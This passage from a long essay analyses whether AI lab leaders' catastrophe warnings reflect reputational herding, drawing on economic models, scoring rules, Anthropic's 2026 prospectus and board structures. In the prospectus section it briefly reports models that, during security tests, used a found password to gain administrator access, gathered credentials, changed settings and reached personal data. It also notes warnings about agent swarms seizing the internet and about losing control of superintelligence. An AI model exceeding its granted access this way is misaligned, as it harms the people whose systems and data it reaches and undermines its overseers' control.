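| Only a safe outcome | 0.46 or 0.53 | 0.29 or 0.62 | 0.33 or 0.80 |

With independent evidence, B always reassures once the safe verdict has 22% of the weight, and in the last column any weight at all is enough. A leader who expected survivors to judge the forecast would therefore have good reason to play down the danger. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have instead signed warnings. So either the later verdict matters little to them, or they have some motive other than a reputation for good judgement, which could be honest worry.

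The asymmetry holds only for forecasts of extinction or something close to it, because few or no people would be left to credit a correct one. Forecasts of a disaster that kills a million people can be scored whether or not it happens, since billions would survive to remember who predicted it.

### What one safe outcome is worth

The two managers could only warn or reassure. A stated probability is even harder to judge, because a single event hardly ever contradicts it. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, another puts it at 25%, and no catastrophe happens. The first person gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 75%, so the evidence favours the first by about 1.3 to 1. A listener who had thought the two equally credible would now lean towards the first by 57% to 43%. This event happens at most once, and it would take about a dozen independent events like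 it to reach odds of 20 to 1.

One catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 12.5 to 1, so it would be far more informative than one good outcome, but it might leave nobody to learn from it.

Waiting for the whole period to pass can take longer than a career. Suppose both people were forecasting the risk between now and 2100 and thought it was the same every year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the 2% forecast by only 1.04 to 1. Forecasts over shorter periods are slightly easier to test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If the decade passes without that happening, the evidence will favour a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by 1.1 to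 1.

Forecasting researchers usually get round this by judging many forecasts together. Of all the events to which a person gives a 25% chance, about a quarter should happen. Researchers also use scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 25%, a person who says 25% will average 0.19 over many such events and a person who says 2% will average 0.24, so someone who knows the chance is 25% does better to say so.

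Honesty is no longer the best strategy if forecasts are scored only when no catastrophe happens. The honest forecaster then scores 0.06 every time and the 2% forecaster scores almost zero. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 0% is best whatever the forecaster believes. Pooling catastrophe forecasts with ordinary ones would avoid this, but only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to catastrophe, and there was little sign in the 2022 forecasting tournament that accurate forecasters agree about catastrophe.

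### Judging experts whose answers nobody can check

Economists have studied experts in this position, though not AI executives. Ottaviani and Sørensen's paper gives the underlying reason for the difficulty. Every expert wants the audience to hold the same flattering belief about them, whatever their evidence. Ordinarily, talk under these conditions conveys nothing, because everyone would send whichever message produced that belief. Reputational talk can be informative only because the audience also sees the outcome, and experts with different evidence expect to fare differently when judged against it. Without an outcome, an expert can at best be indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

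*Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) applies the idea to news. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what they already believed. In the same way, the audience that thought catastrophe was 10% likely rated a lone reassurer above a lone warner. Newspapers that want to look reliable therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, although this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

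Gentzkow and Shapiro's "Media Bias and Reputation" predicts less slant where readers get independent evidence of the truth. If a newspaper forecasts sunshine to please its readers and it rains, they soon know the forecast was wrong. Audiences get little or no such evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the theory implies that leaders would tell each audience roughly what it already thinks. In the model, competition between separately owned newspapers also reduces slant, since one newspaper's report may expose another's. Competition among AI companies would help less if their leaders all rely on the same evidence, because a rival's statement would then expose little.

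Visser and Swank's *On Committees of Experts* (2007) models experts who decide together and care about both making a good decision and seeming well informed. As in Scharfstein and Stein's model, able members tend to see the same thing, so outsiders can take open disagreement as a sign that a member is not able. The members therefore have reason to show a united front in public, even if they disagreed in private.

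Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes the less conventional decision more attractive. For example, suppose the two managers form a committee that approves an unusual project only if both have good signals, and outsiders see the decision but not the signals. The committee approves the project in 500 of the 1,600 pairs. Outsiders then know that the two agreed, so each member's rating rises to 0.60. After a rejection, outsiders can't tell whether the two agreed on a bad signal or disagreed, so each rating falls to 0.45. Members who care enough about these ratings will approve projects that their joint evidence does not justify.

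Joint statements about AI risk partly resemble this. In 2023, leaders of companies that sell AI took the striking step of signing a statement that called it an extinction risk, and signing together suggested that people who knew the technology had reached the same view. But the signers were rivals who accepted a nonprofit's invitation, and they made no joint decision. The theory fits better inside a single company, where executives deliberate in private and then present one position. It gives outsiders a reason to be cautious about counting that position as several opinions.

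*Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019) refines the work on pundits and quacks described earlier, and is the closest model to a forecast that nobody ever scores. It assumes that the true value of a share never becomes known, so the market has to judge a financial analyst from what traders do after each recommendation. In the model, good analysts have accurate evidence and report it honestly, while bad ones say whatever will make them look good. Some traders have a private hint about which kind of analyst they are dealing with, and the question is whether these hints ever become public.

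The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Rüdiger and Vigier's. Suppose a share is worth either $1 or nothing with equal odds, good analysts are right 80% of the time and bad ones guess. Half of all traders act on information and the rest trade at random. An informed trader gets an unfavourable hint about the analyst, of a kind four times as common with bad analysts as with good ones. If dealers think the analyst is 90% likely to be good, the hint lowers the trader's own estimate to 69%, and after a "buy" recommendation the trader values the share at 71 cents. Dealers would charge about 66 cents, so the trader buys, as a trader with no doubts would. If dealers think the analyst is only 30% likely to be good, the same hint leaves the trader valuing the share at 53 cents against a price of about 57, so the trader doesn't buy. Dealers notice the missing order and think less of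 the analyst.

A high reputation therefore hides the evidence that could damage it, because traders who doubt the analyst act as if they didn't. Rüdiger and Vigier show that there is always an equilibrium in which the market eventually learns the truth about the analyst. There may also be one in which a bad analyst is never found out, but only if the analyst knows a fair amount and traders are not too well informed about the analyst. In that equilibrium, the analyst can avoid being found out only by giving useful advice, so the market still learns what the share is worth. If the share's value keeps changing, even an analyst who knows nothing can hide indefinitely.

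AI risk resembles the last case more than the first, since the danger changes with every generation of models. Reactions to a lab leader's warnings correspond to the trades. When governments and journalists act on a warning, they make the leader look credible to the next listener, although none of them has checked the forecast. The leader can also influence these reactions, even though they are supposed to be a test of the leader.

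The stock market also judges a chief executive's message without seeing the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1996 model by Brandenburger and Polak in which the market rates the investment rather than the manager's information. Managers in the model tend to make the decisions that the market already favours.

### Forecasts that come due sooner

Listeners who cannot score a leader's forecasts about catastrophe might use the leader's record on other questions, and lab leaders have made plenty of dated forecasts about coding, jobs and artificial general intelligence. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. By that September, AI was not writing 90% of code across the software industry as a whole. In October, Amodei said the prediction had come true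 inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. The forecast had not specified whose code it meant, so one listener could count it as wrong and another as right.

Anthropic used vaguer words where precise ones carried more legal risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 share prospectus described its models as writing "a large and growing share of our code", which could mean 60% or 95%.

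In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so his forecast cannot fail before May 2030. In April 2024 Musk forecast that general intelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. The two years ended in April 2026, and whether he was right depends on what "smarter" means. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that AI systems now solve some problems beyond human capacity, but Musk's phrase could also mean doing everything a brilliant person does.

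I see little sign that the doubtful forecasts harmed either man. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Young fund managers, by comparison, became 14 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs after trailing their peers by ten points.

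But share buyers were valuing a company, and its chief executive's accuracy is a small part of that. The misses were also easy to forgive. When someone who sells AI that writes code predicts that AI will write all code by spring, the forecast makes the product look good even if it comes true late. Telling investors that progress would stall, just before it sped up, might have been much more damaging. We can therefore learn little from the record so far about how audiences would treat a failed warning.

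Amodei's warning of September 2026 will offer a better test. Ortutay reports that he said a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet in six to twelve months, a period that ends on 12 September 2027. But he warned only that AI could do this, so if no swarm appears, he may reasonably argue that the capability existed and nobody used it, or that companies took precautions because of warnings like his. The outside evaluators whom he wants inside every leading company would be well placed to settle the narrower question of capability by testing models on an isolated copy of a network.

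### Risk statements that carry legal liability

Most of lab leaders' statements about danger carry no direct penalty if they are wrong, but those in a prospectus can. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration document, the S-1, which contains the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer of the shares can sue every director and everyone who signed the document, normally including the chief executive, if it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. Another part of the U.S. Code protects some forward-looking statements from lawsuits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering.

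Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. By Ortutay's count, risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Musk's SpaceX, which also owns an AI lab. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and the one in Meta's original filing at 15,600. The most quoted sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives in full, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

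The sentence reports that people are concerned, which is true whether or not they are right. It applies only to AI without proper safeguards and gives neither a probability nor a date, so no future event could show it to be false. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical close reading, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Hubinger was much plainer, saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low.

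Nolan points out that Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 25%. The gap between his remarks and the filing doesn't prove that either is insincere, because the law gives a company reasons to mention a danger without quantifying it. Shareholders sue after losing money, so a missing warning might give them grounds to sue, while one that never comes true would not. This is the reverse of the safe-outcome case, in which only warners could be shown to be wrong. The legal incentive encourages long lists of risks, so the length of Anthropic's section is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Giving a number would add legal risk, because a shareholder's lawyer would have something specific to attack if the company wrote 5% and its own researchers believed 10%.

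The filing is far more exact about past incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. In one case, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Somebody could check all of this, and an omission could be costly. Liability therefore pushes the company to give details of incidents, which may help outsiders estimate the danger themselves, but it doesn't push the company to disclose its own estimate.

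Insurance might have provided a check on these forecasts, because an insurer that sets a premium for a catastrophe is backing a probability with money. But Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, can cover, Nolan reports. Anthropic's share price is no substitute, because investors, like the survivors who judge a warning, are paid only if the worst doesn't happen. A buyer who thought extinction 25% likely would have no reason to pay less for Anthropic than for anything else, since cash would be equally worthless afterwards.

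Copying does not explain the extinction sentence very well. By Mills's account, no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a filing, so Anthropic had no standard wording to copy, but later companies will. If the next AI company to sell shares uses nearly the same words, outsiders will not be able to tell whether its leaders share Anthropic's concern or its lawyers reused a sentence that had already been filed without trouble.

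## Who judges lab leaders and what they can lose

Several groups judge a lab leader, including shareholders who can sue. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, by contrast, a single labour market forms one opinion of each manager's ability and pays accordingly. The head of an AI company has to satisfy a board and whoever controls it, and also depends on investors, staff, governments and the public. These groups want different things, and most of them cannot dismiss the leader.

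### Several audiences instead of one labour market

A board hears more of a leader's private reasoning than outsiders do, but it mostly cares whether the business is doing well and whether the leader is honest with it. Investors care about profit, and Axios reports that they press AI companies to build fast. Their opinion affects a leader through the share price. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the November offer price of $83, the 20% that Amodei would keep is worth about $4 billion. A remark that lowered the share price by 1% would cost him about $40 million, whereas the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model can lose only their reputations.

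Staff can leave, and rivals are eager to hire them. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Of these groups, researchers are the best placed to assess a leader's judgement of danger, because they work with the same systems. Governments can restrict a company's models or let it cooperate with rivals. The public can buy a different chatbot or elect a different government.

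A public statement reaches all of these people at once, so a leader who wants to look able must decide whose opinion matters most. Suppose that staff think a catastrophe is 70% likely, investors think it is 10% likely, and nobody will ever learn the outcome. By the earlier calculation for a lone speaker, a leader who warns rather than reassures gains 12 points of reputation among staff and loses 26 among investors, so the leader will warn only if the staff's opinion carries more than about 68% of the weight. Two leaders with similar staff and similar investors would make similar statements even if neither had heard the other.

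### How secure each leader is

In Zwiebel's model, average managers follow the industry standard because they fear dismissal, so the model applies only where the threat is real. In the earlier example, a manager gained $100,000 by innovating, and the added risk of dismissal cost at most about $184,000. If the employer carried out only half of its threatened dismissals, that maximum would fall to about $92,000, less than the gain, and every manager would innovate.

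Founders of technology companies often have strong protection from dismissal. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Companies usually adopt this structure so that founders can sell most of the company and keep most of the votes.

| Leader | Who could remove the leader | Protection |
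|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | More than half of the votes, with under 15% of the shares |
| Musk, SpaceX and its AI lab | Nobody without Musk's consent | Shares with extra votes, created before SpaceX went public in June 2026 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | A majority of the board, most of which a trust elects | The founders' special share, and possibly the staff |
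| Altman, OpenAI | The board | Support from staff and investors, as in 2023 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Scientific standing and offers from elsewhere |

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

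The dispute suggests that the staff's opinion can count for more than the board's, though the staff may have been thinking less about Altman's judgement than about their own shares, which many hoped to sell soon. Because the dispute was about honesty, it does not show what a board would do to a leader whose forecasts were wrong. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026), and he remained chief executive.

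Hassabis is an employee. On 5 August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Google's next flagship model was months late at the time, but Nolan does not report that anyone forced Hassabis out. The company described the change as the formal end of his gradual move away from management. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

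Hassabis therefore no longer ran the laboratory from day to day when he endorsed the pacing plan five weeks later. He expressed a reservation about the details, the sort of caution Zwiebel would expect from an executive with a post to lose. But he had already handed over the most exposed part of the job, and as a Nobel laureate he would soon find other work if he lost his post.

### Control of Anthropic before and after the share sale

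Amodei's position is harder to classify. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats in early October 2026, when the company was still private. Holders of common shares had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors with preferred shares had elected one more director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to keep the company to its public mission, chose the other four, but one of those seats was empty. If the trust's three directors had tried to dismiss Amodei and the other three had opposed them, the vote would have tied, and the chief executive breaks ties. Unless that rule excludes votes on the chief executive's own job, the trust's directors could not have dismissed him on their own until the trust filled the empty seat.

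The share sale in November gave the founders more formal power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the aim was to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

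The trust still elects four of the seven directors, so it could in principle assemble a board that would dismiss Amodei. It has no authority over daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that the board's nominating committee can also reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to a staff vote. The founders elect three directors and the trust elects three others outright, so the designated director could cast the deciding vote on Amodei's job. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

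So Amodei has less to fear from shareholders who dislike his warnings than from losing his staff's trust. The threat of dismissal in Zwiebel's model applies most to Hassabis, partly to Altman, and hardly at all to Zuckerberg and Musk. If that threat keeps leaders to a standard statement, those with secure jobs should feel free to depart from it. Zuckerberg did reject the pacing plan, and Amodei proposed it before any other chief executive, but Musk, whose job is at least as secure, joined within hours. Five people are too few to test the prediction.

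### The reaction to Coxon and Hubinger

Employees have more reason than founders to fear dismissal, yet an employee made the bluntest statement of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models for OpenAI and later Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, not that it was fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

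Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied the next day that Coxon was right, and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means getting AI that is far more capable than people to pursue the goals people intend.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many commentators treated Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or an attempt to advertise Anthropic's technology through fear, weeks before the company sold shares.

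Hubinger's peers had given similar estimates. Amodei had said 25% a year earlier, though for a more loosely defined outcome, and Musk and Hinton had given figures of up to 20%. If agreement with peers protects a speaker, it should have protected Hubinger. But evaluators can take peers' statements into account only if they know about them, and Axios reports that millions of people were learning for the first time that AI researchers discuss such odds. These people were more likely to compare Hubinger with engineers in other industries. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Sharing the blame requires an audience that follows the industry, such as investors, staff and journalists, rather than most of the public.

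The statement seems to have done Hubinger little harm within the industry. The Straits Times still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science when it covered the company's share prospectus in late October. In the same week as Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, and wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without better alignment methods. Coxon gave up the most because he left the AI industry, but he chose to leave.

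### When agreement looks like a conspiracy

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) discusses the posts alongside calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk for more government oversight. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang during a podcast interview, and they agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Technology shares slipped that morning because slower development could reduce demand for chips and data centres.

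In Scharfstein and Stein's model, an evaluator who sees two managers agree thinks better of both. But Trump took agreement as a sign that the leaders were working together against the industry's interests, so Altman's and Musk's support did not protect Amodei. Huang, who had dissented, got Trump's approval. The quarrel did not shut Amodei out for long, and on 29 September he stood with Zuckerberg outside the West Wing as Trump briefed reporters after a meeting with AI executives.

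Customers have also objected. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They say the companies made this agreement chiefly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, and they also cite the statement that AI employees signed in July. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

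American courts do not usually accept parallel behaviour alone as proof of an illegal agreement, because competitors may independently respond to the same circumstances in the same way. Economists who study herding face the same problem, since shared evidence, copying and a bargain can all produce matching statements. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

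Both the president's reaction and the lawsuit make public agreement risky. Leaders who want to avoid standing out must now consider that making similar statements within a day of each other may lead to legal action. If leaders respond to this risk, their statements should become less alike in wording and timing, even if their opinions do not change.

Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The statement targeted only Anthropic, although its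 rivals are in the same race. Amodei's warnings had given critics a standard to hold his company to, a disadvantage of speaking out that the herding models omit.

Anthropic's shares started trading the next day and rose 17% while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The sale broke the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

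So neither the company's warnings nor its critics kept buyers away, though they may have lowered the price. In September, Axios had mentioned a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Lichtenberg's figures imply about 17 billion shares, which would make Anthropic worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offer price. But Mowshowitz reports that the company's growth had slowed over the summer, and the market had fallen, so the lower valuation may have nothing to do with talk of extinction.

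### Other explanations for the same statements

No published work seems to apply Scharfstein and Stein's, Zwiebel's or Graham's model to AI leaders' statements. Debate about the leaders' motives is mostly over whether they are sincere or trying to attract business. If leaders are sharing the blame, their public statements should move towards what peers have already said and away from their own private views. The table shows what other explanations predict.

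| Explanation | A prediction that sharing the blame does not make |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders say the same in private as in public, and keep their opinion when peers abandon it |
| Attracting staff | Leaders try to sound more concerned than rivals who want to hire the same researchers |
| Marketing | Warnings stress the power of the company's own products and grow louder when it has something to sell |
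| Shaping regulation | Leaders propose rules that burden others more, and lose enthusiasm when a law would bind their own company |
| Direct gains from agreement | Leaders agree on actions more than on probabilities, and offer to act if rivals do, even where nobody is judging their ability |

Altman and Musk were warning about extinction a decade ago, when few executives did, so they had hardly anyone to copy. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg hoped to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, but Musk went on making them. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is also good evidence of sincerity. He agreed in public with a man who had just attacked his employer, and admitted that the company had no plan, which is unlikely to impress customers or anyone assessing his competence. Altman's record is more ambiguous. He sounded less worried in 2023 and 2024 and more worried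 again in 2026, but an honest person could have changed his mind twice as the technology developed.

Wanting to attract staff would explain why heads of specialised labs sound more worried than heads of large technology companies. The labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom are worried themselves, while Huang's company mainly needs customers for its chips. It would also explain why Amodei goes further than his rivals, which a leader who only wanted to share the blame would avoid doing. Coxon's resignation suggests this strategy has limits, since his employer's warnings did not persuade him to stay.

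Marketing best explains remarks that both warn and boast, such as Altman's comment that models are becoming superhuman in many of their abilities. It is a poor explanation for a call to slow down that made technology shares fall. Anthropic had the most to sell when it published its prospectus, yet Mowshowitz found that it played down the danger there. Legal caution may be part of the reason, but a company that believed fear sells would have found a way to use fear there.

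California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. People who suspect the companies of trying to shape regulation can point to this opposition, but Musk supported the bill, and Meta had never warned of extinction. Opposition to one bill is also weak evidence of bad faith, because leaders can believe in a danger and still think a particular law is badly written.

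Direct gains from agreement fit the events of September most closely. Suppose a company gains $3 billion by slowing down if its main rival does too, loses $5 billion if it slows down alone, and neither gains nor loses by keeping its pace. It should slow down only if it thinks the rival is at least 62.5% likely to do the same. Altman, Musk and Hassabis may have learned little about the danger from Amodei's essay, but they learned that a rival was willing to slow down. This is enough to explain how they could endorse the plan within a day, and why they agreed on a course of action without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. AI employees described the same problem in their July statement, quoted by Huamani, as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

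The subscribers' lawsuit could provide the private evidence that economists usually lack. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages from before 12 September. Messages in which Altman or Hassabis already favoured a slowdown would support sincere belief as the explanation, and messages in which rivals discussed terms would support direct gains. If the messages showed that a leader privately thought the plan mistaken but endorsed it to avoid being the only one to refuse, that would be the clearest case so far of sharing the blame.
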